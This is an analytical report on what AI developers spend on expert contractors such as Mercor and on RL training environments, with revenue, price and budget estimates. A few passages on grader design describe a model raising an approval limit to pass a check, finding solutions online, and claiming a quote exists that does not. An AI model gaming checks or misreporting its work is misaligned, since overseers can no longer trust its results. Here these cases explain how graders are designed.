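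June 2026 may have been exceptional too. A run rate of $2 billion means that Mercor billed about $167 million that month, which leaves $447 million for January to May, or about $89 million a month. At that pace Mercor would bill a little under $1.1 billion a year. In May Mercor disclosed that it was paying contractors over $14 million a week, according to 周一笑, or about $730 million a year. Since experts receive about two thirds of what customers pay, these payments also suggest that Mercor was billing about $1.1 billion a year.

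Mercor's business seems to have been fairly steady for the first five months of 2026 and then to have nearly doubled in June. The steady period included a setback. 茄子 reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July. Sacra's estimate for October suggests that the June jump lasted, but the jump could have come from a new contract, a large one-off sale or the timing of invoices.

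### From dollars to hours of work

Experts received about two thirds of the $614 million, or roughly $410 million. At a reported average of $95 an hour, that pays for about 4.3 million hours. A full-time worker puts in about 1,000 hours in half a year, so Mercor was paying for the equivalent of about 4,300 full-time workers.

Many more people than that did the work. Mercor counted over 30,000 active contractors a week in May, so $14 million comes to an average of about $470 each, or about five hours' work a week at $95 an hour. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Foody writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid to train frontier AI models". The contractors active each week in May were about 0.6% of that number.

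The estimate of 4.3 million hours depends heavily on the average wage, and wages vary widely. Mercor advertised $70 to $80 an hour for lawyers who were fluent in Chinese and English and had practiced in China for at least two years. Pay was much lower on Musen, the code name for a project on short videos for Meta. Its chat group had over 5,000 members at one point. Some contractors told Forbes that they were earning $21 an hour when the project ended abruptly in November 2025, and that they were then invited to another at $16. A Mercor spokesperson disputed the report, and Foody later said the company had told recruits the work was temporary. If projects like this brought the average down to $40 an hour, the same $410 million would pay for more than ten million hours.

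Mercor's daily payouts are another check on the two-thirds share. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, a TechCrunch report from October 2025, Mercor said it was paying out more than $1.5 million a day. Spread over the 181 days from January to June 2026, $410 million is about $2.3 million a day, or 50% more than the October figure. The May disclosure comes to at least $2 million a day. These figures are close enough to make the two-thirds share believable, and they show payments to experts rising much more slowly than the run rates in the headlines.

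Spending can rise because experts work more hours or because each hour costs more. Mercor's run rate rose about 22-fold during 2025. Average pay cannot have risen nearly that much, so most of the increase must have come from additional hours. The 50% rise in daily payouts could have come from either. If average pay stayed at $95, hours also rose by 50%, but if average pay rose from $63 to $95, hours did not grow at all. Pay for the scarcest specialists may well have risen. Foody told TechCrunch in 2025 that Mercor paid experts up to $200 an hour, and in 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400. No report gives average pay at two dates, which would be needed to separate growth in hours from growth in pay.

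Across the industry, the shift from general workers to specialists has probably increased spending more than raises have. A developer that replaces 1,000 hours of general work at $20 an hour with 1,000 hours of specialist work at $95 an hour spends nearly five times as much for the same number of hours.

The contracting firm's own share also affects what customers pay. Mercor's gross margin, the part of its billing left after the direct cost of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If that direct cost consists entirely of experts' pay, customers paid $137 for every $100 that experts received in 2025, and $149 in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor's revenue would then rise 9% even if experts did the same work for the same pay.

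Prices also differ between firms. TBPN Digest reports that Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale. If so, Surge's $1 billion of revenue in 2024 would have paid for about 23% to 57% as much work as Scale's $870 million.

### Mercor's customers and investors

Makers of AI models provided about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $560 million. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Mercor's fundraising documents also list the financial firms Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers.

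Depending on so few customers is risky because they can easily switch, and an established firm can quickly lose business. One of The Information's articles argues that these startups have no lasting advantage over one another. Developers such as Anthropic have tried many of them, and teams or even individual researchers often sign their own contracts, each worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. A new firm can therefore reach a run rate of $10 million quickly.

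Mercor tells investors that it will come to rely on customers in other industries. It forecasts nearly $69 billion of gross revenue in 2030, with 57% from the 2,000 largest companies on Fortune's list and less than a third from model developers, according to 周一笑. A third of $69 billion is $23 billion, and model developers were paying Mercor about $1.1 billion a year in early 2026. Even under this forecast, then, developers could be spending up to 20 times as much. A fundraising document is a poor guide to 2030, but it shows that Mercor was pitching a business whose original customers would keep buying.

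Investors valued Mercor at $250 million in September 2024, $2 billion in February 2025 and $10 billion in October 2025. In November 2026 the company announced that it had raised $750 million from investors including Nvidia, Benchmark and Salesforce, at a valuation of $20 billion. The round let employees sell shares they already owned, so some of the money may have gone to them rather than to the company.

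Mercor's valuation has fallen relative to its revenue, from about 27 times its run rate in February 2025 to about seven times Sacra's estimate in November 2026. That is normal as a company gets larger and its growth slows, but concern about losing a few large customers could have the same effect. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* puts Surge's valuation higher than Mercor's, at $25 billion or more.

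### Why sellers' revenue is a poor measure of developers' spending

A firm's revenue can grow because it takes customers from another firm. When OpenAI stopped using Scale and bought elsewhere, its new suppliers' revenue grew even if OpenAI's total spending did not change. Adding the firms' revenue together removes most of this effect. Scale, Surge and Mercor together billed roughly $1.9 billion to $2.1 billion in 2024 and about $2.8 billion in 2025. Their combined billings therefore grew by between a third and a half, in a year when Mercor's run rate rose 22-fold. Including Handshake, which started its AI business around the beginning of 2025, would raise the 2025 figure somewhat.

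Growth probably sped up in 2026. Even if Scale and Surge only matched their 2025 revenue, and Mercor and Handshake billed no faster in the second half of 2026 than early in the year, the four firms would bill about $4.2 billion that year. But the totals for both years depend on the poorly supported figure for Surge, and Scale's revenue includes a growing amount from customers who are not AI developers.

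Adding the firms' revenues together can count the same spending twice, because one firm may supply another, as Mercor did when it recruited engineers for Scale. Suppose a developer pays Scale $100 for an hour of an engineer's time, and Scale pays Mercor $70 of that. Their combined revenue is $170, although the developer spent only $100. Mercor later began dealing with developers directly. In the example, combined revenue would then fall to $100 while the developer's spending stayed the same. The totals for 2024 may therefore be too high, in which case spending has grown faster since then than they suggest.

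Developers also employ their own staff to collect data, and contracting firms' revenue doesn't include that spending. Mercor's documents describe an arrangement for customers who want to do more themselves, in which the developer keeps control of the data and uses its own software, while Mercor finds, screens and manages the experts. A developer that switches to this arrangement may pay Mercor less for the same number of hours of expert work, so sellers' revenue could fall even if developers want just as much human knowledge as before.

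Not all the revenue pays for experts' time, either. The same firms sell environments, and Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune in 2026. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes vendors paying large sums for companies' code repositories, which contain real bugs and engineers' fixes. A coding environment made from such a repository may need little new human work, but its sale can be counted in the same revenue total as a year of rubrics written by lawyers.

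Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. The estimate is weakly supported because it came from two entrepreneurs in the data business who relied on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. It covers every kind of data service, and there is no separate figure for environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

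The sales that reporters have traced to particular firms are much smaller. Chinese customers provided about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $7 million, which is less than $30 million a year. AfterQuery, a smaller firm, gets about half of its $100 million run rate from Chinese customers. Together the two firms sell about $80 million a year to China. If the estimate is right, Surge, Turing and others must be selling more than $400 million a year there. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова, 2026) reports that in December Foody put the Chinese share of Mercor's revenue at under 1%. He was answering a public attack by the head of Micro1, a competitor. Mercor still plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as customers (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

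Revenue tracks expert work less closely when a firm sells the same product to several buyers. The firm can resell a finished dataset or environment at almost no extra cost, so a second sale adds revenue but no expert hours. ChinaTalk reports that some American developers pay up to four or five times as much for an exclusive product. The amount of expert work behind a $1 million sale may therefore depend on whether the sale is exclusive.

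### What happened after DeepSeek

In early 2025, this market seemed like it might shrink. DeepSeek had released R1 in January, which it trained largely by RL with automatic scoring. If a model could learn to reason from scored attempts, developers might need far fewer people to write answers. The Information asked in a headline whether DeepSeek would hurt Scale AI's business model.

Sales instead rose over the next year and a half. Investors put $100 million into Mercor in February 2025, the month after R1 came out. Mercor's run rate grew from $75 million that month to $2 billion in June 2026. Handshake built nearly all of its AI business after R1. Scale lost important customers, but they left because of Meta's investment and went to Scale's competitors.

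The prediction may still have been right about some kinds of work. Automatic scoring could have reduced demand for worked answers while increasing demand for tasks and rubrics. The contracting firms do not publish separate revenue for each product, so their totals do not show whether developers bought more of everything or replaced one kind of expert work with another.

Some of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors became customers of American data firms. Alibaba bought software-engineering environments from Mercor, according to data that ChinaTalk obtained. Tencent had a list of training data it wanted from American firms, covering finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves.

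## What automated environments cost and how much human work they contain

When Alibaba buys an environment from Mercor, part of the price pays for software and part may pay for professionals who wrote the tasks inside it. The split indicates how much human knowledge a developer is buying.

A copy of a customer-management program is a good example because building one takes nearly every kind of work that goes into an environment. Companies use programs such as Salesforce to track their customers, the quotes they send and the complaints they receive. Developers want models that can operate these programs, but no company would let a half-trained model make thousands of mistakes in its real records, so developers pay for copies.

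### Building the copy

Suppose one task in the copy is to prepare a quote for a hospital group that wants 40 more software licences at a list price of $1,200 each. Its contract entitles it to 20% off, and company policy requires a manager to approve any discount above 15%. The right result is a quote for 40 × $1,200 × 0.8 = $38,400 on the hospital group's record, waiting for approval and not yet sent.

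Software engineers build the program itself. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes companies that hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. A customer-management program is harder to copy than a delivery site's menu because its parts affect one another. For instance, approving a quote might change the sales forecast and send an email. The copy must also return to the same starting state before every rollout so that the model's 64 attempts are all at the same task. Language models can write much of the code, but the results are often poor. A researcher at one AI developer complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful".

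The program then needs data, such as customer records. CoreCraft, Surge AI's simulation of an online shop for computer parts, contains more than 2,500 records and other items of 14 types, and models have 23 tools for working with them, according to *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026). The contents include customers' loyalty tiers and past purchases, and support tickets of differing priority, according to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). Engineers can have a model invent all this data, and *AgentMercury* (2026) reports a collection of 4,326 synthetic companies. But invented records may be too tidy. After a merger, a real database might list a hospital group twice under different names, with its discount on only one record. Such oddities may be one reason to buy real data. Mercor's competitor micro1 will spend $1 billion on company data within 12 months, according to *micro1 commits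 $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026).

Domain experts usually write the tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, finance professionals help define financial tasks, and doctors help define medical ones. A sales manager, for example, knows which discounts cause trouble and what a careless colleague would forget. One founder told Barber and Denain that such knowledge and skill at prompting models matter more for writing tasks than knowledge of machine learning. The work can be intricate. Scale's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises tasks that each take 50 to 100 tool calls.

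An expert, here the sales manager, describes a correct result, and an engineer writes the grader, a program that checks for it. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) argue in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a Salesforce test with 555 customer-management tasks, that a grader should look at the outcome, the steps the model took, whether the model would be practical to run and whether it followed policy. They also stress that what a model says it did can differ from what it did. For example, a model can tell the hospital group that its quote is waiting for approval when no quote exists. A grader that checks only the message would pass this attempt, so it has to inspect the database too. It should also check that the model didn't change anybody else's records.

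Then somebody has to look for ways the model could cheat. A grader might check that the total is right and that no quote above the approval limit went out without a manager's consent. If the model has an administrator's permissions, it can raise the limit from 15% to 25% and send the quote itself. The quote passes both checks because the total is right and the new limit doesn't require approval. An engineer who reads the rollouts may notice this and remove the permission, and then has to look for the next loophole. In coding environments, a model might look up the solution online or open a later version of the repository that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that it takes "many many iterations".

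Developers can mostly automate the measurement of difficulty by running a model on each task and counting its successes. People still have to investigate tasks that the model never solves and choose a good mix of tasks. One interviewee suggested including some tasks with a pass rate of zero, some at 5% and some at 30%, so that the model always has something slightly harder to learn. Another wanted the tasks to draw on shared skills, so that practice on one would help with others. The same tasks will be easier for a stronger model, so the developer has to repeat this process.

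Experts wrote the rubrics that produce the scores in CoreCraft, but the training itself needs no experts. Surge used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in CoreCraft. After one pass through the training tasks, the model's success rate on tasks it had not trained on rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

A developer that buys an environment can use it for RL, use it as a test, or save the model's successful attempts and train on them as demonstrations. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumbered requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one. But a founder said that developers behind the leaders tend to prefer training on demonstrations, because large-scale RL is hard to run. Sellers don't always know which use their customers have in mind.

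### What developers pay

The best public source on prices is Barber and Denain's study, which Epoch AI published in January 2026. They held calls with nine people, received written answers from nine more, and had another four check their findings.

| What the developer buys | Price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | Around $300,000 | One interviewee |
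| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees |
| An unusually complex software-engineering task | $20,000, rarely | Interviewees |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price | Two founders, independently |

The range for tasks is the most reliable of these figures, since sellers and a researcher at a newer developer both gave it. The $300,000 figure comes from one person. These seem to be the latest public prices per task, because later reports mostly cover sellers' revenue and fundraising.

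Simple website copies cannot account for much of the spending. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent, its model for operating websites. At $20,000 each, 500 copies would cost only $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

Tasks can easily cost more than the software around them. A copy of an office program may support hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 copy of a customer-management program comes with 300 tasks at $1,000 each, the tasks make up half the total cost. If the same tasks come with a $20,000 website, they make up 94%. Their share also grows over time, because the developer can keep the software but has to replace tasks that the model has mastered.

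If experts receive two thirds of what the customer pays and earn $95 an hour, as at Mercor, a $200 task pays for at most about an hour and a half of expert work, and a $2,000 task for at most about 14 hours. The actual hours are probably lower, since some of the money must pay for engineering and checking. On the same assumptions, a rubric that takes ten hours to write would cost about $1,400, so a task at the bottom of the price range cannot include such a rubric.

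The higher price for exclusive use probably reflects the vendor's lost sales. A vendor that could license an environment to four or five developers loses nothing by selling it to only one at four or five times the price. Exclusivity keeps the developer's competitors from training on the same tasks, but this advantage doesn't last, because environments lose value as models improve. ChinaTalk suggests that eventually a developer might as well have GPT-6 Astra build an environment for making slides.

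### Why a bad task costs more than its price

The computing power for training on a task may cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost for Mechanize, a company that sells environments. They expected that a typical rollout would soon produce about 500,000 tokens. They valued a million tokens at $15, the price that the developer xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model, and assumed 64 rollouts per task:

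500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480

Developers reuse tasks, both in experiments and in training the models they release. Assuming five uses, the total comes to $2,400 per task.

This was a forecast for about August 2026, although Barber and Denain quote it as a current estimate. Erdil and colleagues put a typical rollout at the time of writing, August 2025, at around 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 for all five uses. The price per token is also debatable. Erdil and colleagues argue that a developer that uses computing power for training gives up the chance to sell it to customers. But the developer gives up less if customers don't want any more at that price. If the computing power really cost a third of the selling price, the forecast total would be $800. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software-engineering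 task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at between ten cents and a dollar each. Mechanize also has an interest in persuading developers that buying cheap tasks costs them more in the end.

The argument works even with smaller numbers, as long as computing is expensive relative to the task. By Mechanize's estimate, a developer that trains on a defective $200 task all five times wastes $2,400 of computing power, or 12 times what it paid for the task. Suppose that one in five of its cheap tasks is defective, and that paying a second expert $200 to solve each task independently would reduce this to one in twenty. The check would save an average of 0.15 × $2,400 = $360 in computing per task, which is more than the $200 it costs. If the computing cost only $480 per task, the check would save $72 and the developer would do better to skip it.

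So spending more on computing power can give a developer a reason to buy more human work. Erdil and colleagues expect developers to raise spending on both at about the same rate. In August 2025, they predicted that tasks for leading models would soon cost a few thousand dollars each. Five months later, most of the prices that Barber and Denain heard were still below that.

A sensible developer would catch some bad tasks before spending the whole $2,400. If a mistake in the reference answer makes a task impossible, a trial with eight rollouts costs $60 on Mechanize's assumptions, and eight failures would be a reason to have somebody check the task. A task with a loophole is more dangerous because the model may pass it. In the customer-management example, all eight rollouts might fail without using the loophole, and then one of the next 64 might pass by raising the approval limit. Training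 would then reinforce changing the rules, and the $2,400 doesn't include the cost of undoing that habit.

### How much human work different environments contain

Mathematics and programming need the least new human work. For many mathematics problems, the only software needed is a program that compares answers. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated process that turns public code into programming tasks. It starts with 450,000 proposed changes from about 30,000 repositories. A language model works out how to install each project, and the process keeps a change only if some tests fail before it and pass afterwards. This leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original changes. Another method, SWE-smith, has models insert new bugs into working code. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from public repositories to train its V3.2 model.

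No expert had to write those tasks, but programmers had already found the bugs, fixed them and written the tests for their own reasons. An AI developer's bill for coding environments may therefore greatly understate how much human knowledge is in them. But private code costs money, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired failed startups just for their repositories.

Environments for office software need more new work, because companies seldom leave behind tasks with ready-made tests. An expert has to invent the hospital group's request and work out that the answer is $38,400. After that, a program can score every attempt by checking the database.

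Environments for open-ended professional work take the most human work, because no database entry shows whether a slide presentation is persuasive. ChinaTalk gives the example of a vendor that hires management consultants and designers to write a rubric for good slides or to grade sample decks. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's Brendan Foody describes a legal environment that lawyers from top firms helped build. In these cases, the experts supply both the task and the standard for judging the result.

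The investor Brian Zhan puts nearly everything on the market into this last group. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a talk at a machine-learning conference, he says that environment startups sell "human feedback in a simulator". He argues that people supply opinions instead of measurements, and he prefers companies that get their rewards from the physical world, such as Periodic Labs, which tests new materials by experiment. His description fits the slides and the legal work, where it is close to Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement. It fits the hospital group's quote less well, because the $38,400 figure is not an opinion. Someone chose the approval policy, but a real employee would have to follow it too.

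Many environments combine these kinds of scoring. CoreCraft simulates ordinary support software, but experts wrote criteria for each task, and a model has to satisfy all of them to pass. Scoring for coding tasks is also becoming less automatic. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that solutions that pass the same tests can differ in how well they are designed. A founder described newer coding environments that include the work-tracking program engineers use as well as the code. A model may pass every test in such an environment and still do the job in a way an experienced engineer would reject, so the developer needs engineers to say what else matters.

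### Why office work became the growth area

Developers started with mathematics and programming because those were the easiest fields to score. By January 2026, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics "might be shrinking", and a founder said that practice at it did less to improve a model's other skills. Demand for coding remained strong, and another founder expected office work to "explode" that year, because developers look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. For example, companies already pay people to update customer records, and a program can check the result.

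Models also had plenty left to learn there. Mercor's chief argues in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* (Foody, 2026) that models can pass nearly any exam but stall on a beginner's task in a real workplace. He was announcing the purchase of a company that sells practice at such tasks, but Surge's results from early 2026 give his claim some support. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved fewer than 35% of CoreCraft's tasks. Surge also sells environments, and newer models have since replaced all three, but a pass rate in that range is well suited to training.

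Developers need copies of websites partly because the owners of the real ones may not let models use them. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. But Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help create environments or tasks, since they know their own products best.

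### Specialist sellers and expert-data firms

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Most had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Fleet, one of the fastest-growing, copies programs such as Salesforce and Excel. The Information reported in the spring of 2026 that Fleet's run rate had risen from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million, and that investors were discussing a valuation of about $750 million. Fleet calculates its run rate by multiplying its latest quarter's billings by four, so it had billed about $15 million in three months. According to Sacra, Fleet's first customers were large financial and insurance companies that wanted custom environments, and demand from AI developers then sped up its growth.

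Mechanize concentrates on software engineering and sells to leading AI developers. *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the company has offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000. At $2,000 a task, it would have to sell 250 tasks a year to pay one such salary, about one every working day. Either its engineers work quickly, perhaps with models' help, or its tasks sell for more than the usual range. A high price would fit the company's argument that careful work on each task is worthwhile, and the engineers would themselves be the experts.

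Firms that built their business on expert data now sell environments too. Surge has a separate unit for them, and Scale says that nearly half of its new training projects involve them, according to Sacra's *Competitors Bundling Environments and Labor*. One founder told Barber and Denain that these firms' main advantage is that they can find people quickly when a developer suddenly wants many more tasks. Another founder said that experts are not that hard to find, and that the main obstacle to growth is managing them and checking their work.

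Mercor entered the market for training environments by buying startups. In February 2026 it acquired Sepal AI, which made training data, tests and environments (Orrick, *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI*, 2026). In July it acquired Deeptune, which had recreated hundreds of business applications. Fortune (2026) had reported in March that Deeptune raised $43 million to simulate the work of accountants, customer-support staff and the engineers who keep software running. Mercor's founder, Brendan Foody, was among the investors. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, quotes him as saying that a later purchase was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing. Neither Mercor nor Deeptune disclosed the price of the acquisition.

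Much as in the customer-management example, Deeptune's engineers build the program, and Mercor's experts write the tasks and decide what counts as success. Mercor was buying from Deeptune before the deal. The combined company can sell a developer the whole environment.

Developers are also trying to depend less on these sellers. Kourabi and Patel think that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, and is often a new company's first customer, to make environments cheaper and more standard. OpenAI is building its own team to collect human data, which would save it the contracting firms' margin but not the experts' pay. Google needs fewer copies of office software because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail.

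## Expert labour, environments and computing power in developers' budgets

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI expected its data costs to fall from $500 million that year to $200 million in the years after, according to The Decoder, which cited financial documents that The Information had reviewed. In September 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI now expected these costs to rise, from about $1 billion that year to $8 billion in 2030, counting both human experts and environments. The article described OpenAI and Anthropic teaching models to use Salesforce, the customer-support program Zendesk and Cerner's health-records software.

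OpenAI also raised its computing forecasts over the same period, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* and *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. But it had expected computing to become more expensive all along, whereas it had originally expected data costs to fall and now expected them to rise steeply.

| Date of report | Data costs | Training costs for 2026 |
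|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $500 million in 2024, falling to $200 million | $10 billion, plus $5 billion for research |
| September 2025 | $1 billion in 2025, $8 billion in 2030 | $19 billion |
| Early 2026 | No figure | $32 billion |

Part of the reversal may come from what OpenAI counted as data. The 2024 figure may include fees to media companies for their articles, and it may leave out environments, which the 2025 figure includes. If spending on experts did fall to $200 million by 2025, as OpenAI had planned, environments would have cost $800 million that year. This is hard to believe when even Fleet, one of the fastest-growing sellers, had a run rate of only $1 million in late 2025. So OpenAI was probably spending more on experts than it had planned. The 2030 forecast of $8 billion is harder to interpret, because it could consist of $7.8 billion for environments and $200 million for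 everything else.

The $1 billion figure is also more reliable than the $8 billion one. OpenAI has been fairly good at predicting its cash burn for the current year. In September 2025 it expected to burn about $9 billion that year, and it burned about $8 billion. Its longer forecasts have been much less reliable. In early 2025 it expected to burn $11 billion in 2028, but it had raised that forecast to $47 billion by September and $85 billion by early 2026. A forecast of data spending in 2030 could be off by as much, in either direction.

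The reported figures for OpenAI's actual spending don't show how much went on data. According to TechSpot, documents obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron put the company's research and development spending at $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing power. The other $8.59 billion had to cover researchers' pay, other suppliers and data. If data did cost $1 billion in 2025, it made up about 5% of research and development spending that year, compared with about 6% in 2024.

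### One purchase under three rules

OpenAI's forecast puts experts and environments under one heading, and the two would be hard to separate even with all the invoices. For example, the hospital group's quote is a task that a sales manager writes for the engineers' copy of a customer-management program. At the prices used above, the task costs $1,000, and its share of a $300,000 copy with 300 tasks is another $1,000. Training on it five times costs $2,400 in computing power by Mechanize's estimate. It is hard to say how much of this $4,400 the developer spends on human knowledge.

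If we classify the spending by who made each part, $2,000 counts as human, because people made the task and the program while the model made the attempts. A stricter version counts only the $1,000 for the sales manager's work, since the engineers were copying software that already existed.

The spending can also be classified by what the model learns from. Here the model learns from its own scored attempts and never sees a finished quote, so the whole $4,400 pays for experience and none of it for human data. The classification is less clear when an expert's rubric, rather than a program, is used to score the attempts, as with the lawyer's merger agreement.

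Accountants are more likely to classify the purchase by invoice. Before Mercor bought Deeptune, a developer could buy the program from Deeptune and the task from Mercor, and record $1,000 as an environment and $1,000 as expert data. Since the acquisition, it can buy both on one $2,000 invoice and record the whole amount under either heading, even though the sales manager may have done the same work as before.

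| Rule | Counted as human | Share of the $4,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it: everybody who worked on it | $2,000 | 45% |
| Who made it: the sales manager only | $1,000 | 23% |
| What the model learns from | $0 | 0% |
| Invoice: separate sellers | $1,000 | 23% |
| Invoice: one seller, filed under environments | $0 | 0% |
| Invoice: one seller, filed under expert data | $2,000 | 45% |

If the developer hires the sales manager directly, as OpenAI's own data team might, her pay may appear under staff costs instead, with the pay of the engineers who train the model.

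The human share also depends on how often the developer uses the task. If it trains on the task ten times instead of five, computing costs $4,800 and the total is $6,800. The human part still costs $2,000, so its share falls from 45% to 29%, although the developer needs the sales manager just as much as before.

A change at Scale AI shows how much the results of these rules can differ. In February 2026 Scale's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from "probably" less than a quarter six months earlier. If we classify the work by what models learn from, it had moved a long way towards experience. If we classify it by who made the product, it had changed much less, because people still had to build what the models practised on. Kantrowitz gives the example of banking websites, where trainers have to anticipate almost every step a model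 might take. If we classify it by invoice, nothing had changed, because developers were still paying a data firm.

Rane's figures are shares of work, so they don't directly show whether Scale was doing less of the older kind. Suppose Scale had 100 projects in August 2025, and 25 of them were RL. For RL to reach half by February without cutting any of the other 75, Scale would have needed 75 RL projects, and its total would have grown by 50% in six months. Its revenue grew by only about 15% in all of 2025, so it probably did cut back on other training work. But the customers who left after Meta's investment may have taken that work to its competitors. A project that "involves" RL, in Rane's wording, might also include demonstrations.

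He expects RL to use much more computing power than earlier methods because each attempt at a task takes so many calculations. The shift to RL would therefore increase what developers spend on computing power, which they don't buy from Scale.

### What OpenAI spends on data for each dollar of computing

Outsiders can't separate spending on experts from spending on environments, so the best available comparison is between OpenAI's total data costs and its spending on computing power. Epoch AI draws on reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The reported figure for research computing is $1 billion, but OpenAI spreads this cost over several years. If that period is two years, as Epoch assumes, OpenAI used $2 billion of research computing in 2024. Training and research computing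 would then total $5 billion, rather than the reported $4 billion.

The ratios below are calculated from these figures and OpenAI's forecasts, and OpenAI has not published the ratios itself. The 2026 data figure in the last row assumes that costs rise by the same percentage each year, from $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030.

| Year | Data costs | Computing costs | Data per dollar of computing |
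|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion (training only) | 17 cents |
| 2024 | $0.5 billion | $4 billion (training and research, as reported) | 12.5 cents |
| 2024 | $0.5 billion | $5 billion (with Epoch's estimate for research) | 10 cents |
| 2025 | $1 billion | Over $9 billion (training) | Under 11 cents |
| 2026, as forecast in 2024 | $0.2 billion | $10 billion (training only) | 2 cents |
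| 2026, as forecast in September 2025 | About $1.5 billion | $19 billion (training) | 8 cents |

Whether the ratio fell between 2024 and 2025 depends on what the $9 billion includes. If it covers only training, as The Decoder describes it, the comparable 2024 figure is 17 cents, and data spending fell considerably relative to computing. If it also includes research, the comparable figure is 10 or 12.5 cents, and the ratio changed little. In either case, data costs doubled in a year but grew no faster than computing costs.

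The two forecasts for 2026 are further apart. In 2024 OpenAI seemed to expect that data would soon cost almost nothing compared with computing. By September 2025 it expected to spend about four times as much on data per dollar of training, even though it had nearly doubled its forecast for training. The 2024 ratio could be lower than 2 cents, because The Decoder's summary doesn't give an exact year for the $200 million and computing would cost more in later years.

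For 2030 there is no training forecast from September 2025 to set against the $8 billion for data. But it is possible to work out what training would have to cost for the ratio to stay at 11 cents:

$8 billion ÷ (1 ÷ 9) = $72 billion

Training costs would have to grow by about 40% a year from $19 billion in 2026 to reach that level. OpenAI expected them to double in 2026 alone, so unless growth slowed sharply after that, data would cost less than 11 cents per dollar of training by 2030. In the same month, OpenAI forecast revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and $200 billion in 2030. Data would therefore also fall as a share of revenue, from about 8% to 4%, even though spending on it would grow eightfold.

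Using OpenAI's newer training forecast would mean combining it with an older forecast for data. In early 2026, OpenAI expected training to cost nearly $440 billion through 2030, including $32 billion in 2026 and $65 billion in 2027. If that total starts in 2026, about $343 billion remains for the last three years, or $114 billion a year, and $8 billion of data comes to 7 cents per dollar. But OpenAI had just raised its training forecast for 2026 by two thirds, and may well have raised its data forecast too.

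### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

The best-known figure for Anthropic comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Companies often don't spend what they discuss, so this is weaker evidence than spending recorded in the accounts.

Anthropic published its accounts a year later, when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on October 26. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists three main costs: running Claude for customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. It has no separate line for data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives figures for computing and for fees to the cloud companies that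 resell Claude, but none for contractors or environments. Anthropic probably counts its payments to experts as research and development, which Tom's Hardware describes as mostly computing.

The totals at least limit how large those payments could have been. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company had $12.65 billion of operating expenses in 2025. Computing and infrastructure took $7.33 billion, leaving $5.32 billion for everything else, including salaries. Hovde estimates that each leading developer spends $1 billion a year on labelled data. For Anthropic, that would be about 8% of its operating expenses and 19% of its spending outside computing and infrastructure. Both shares are believable, so the accounts neither confirm the estimate nor rule it out.

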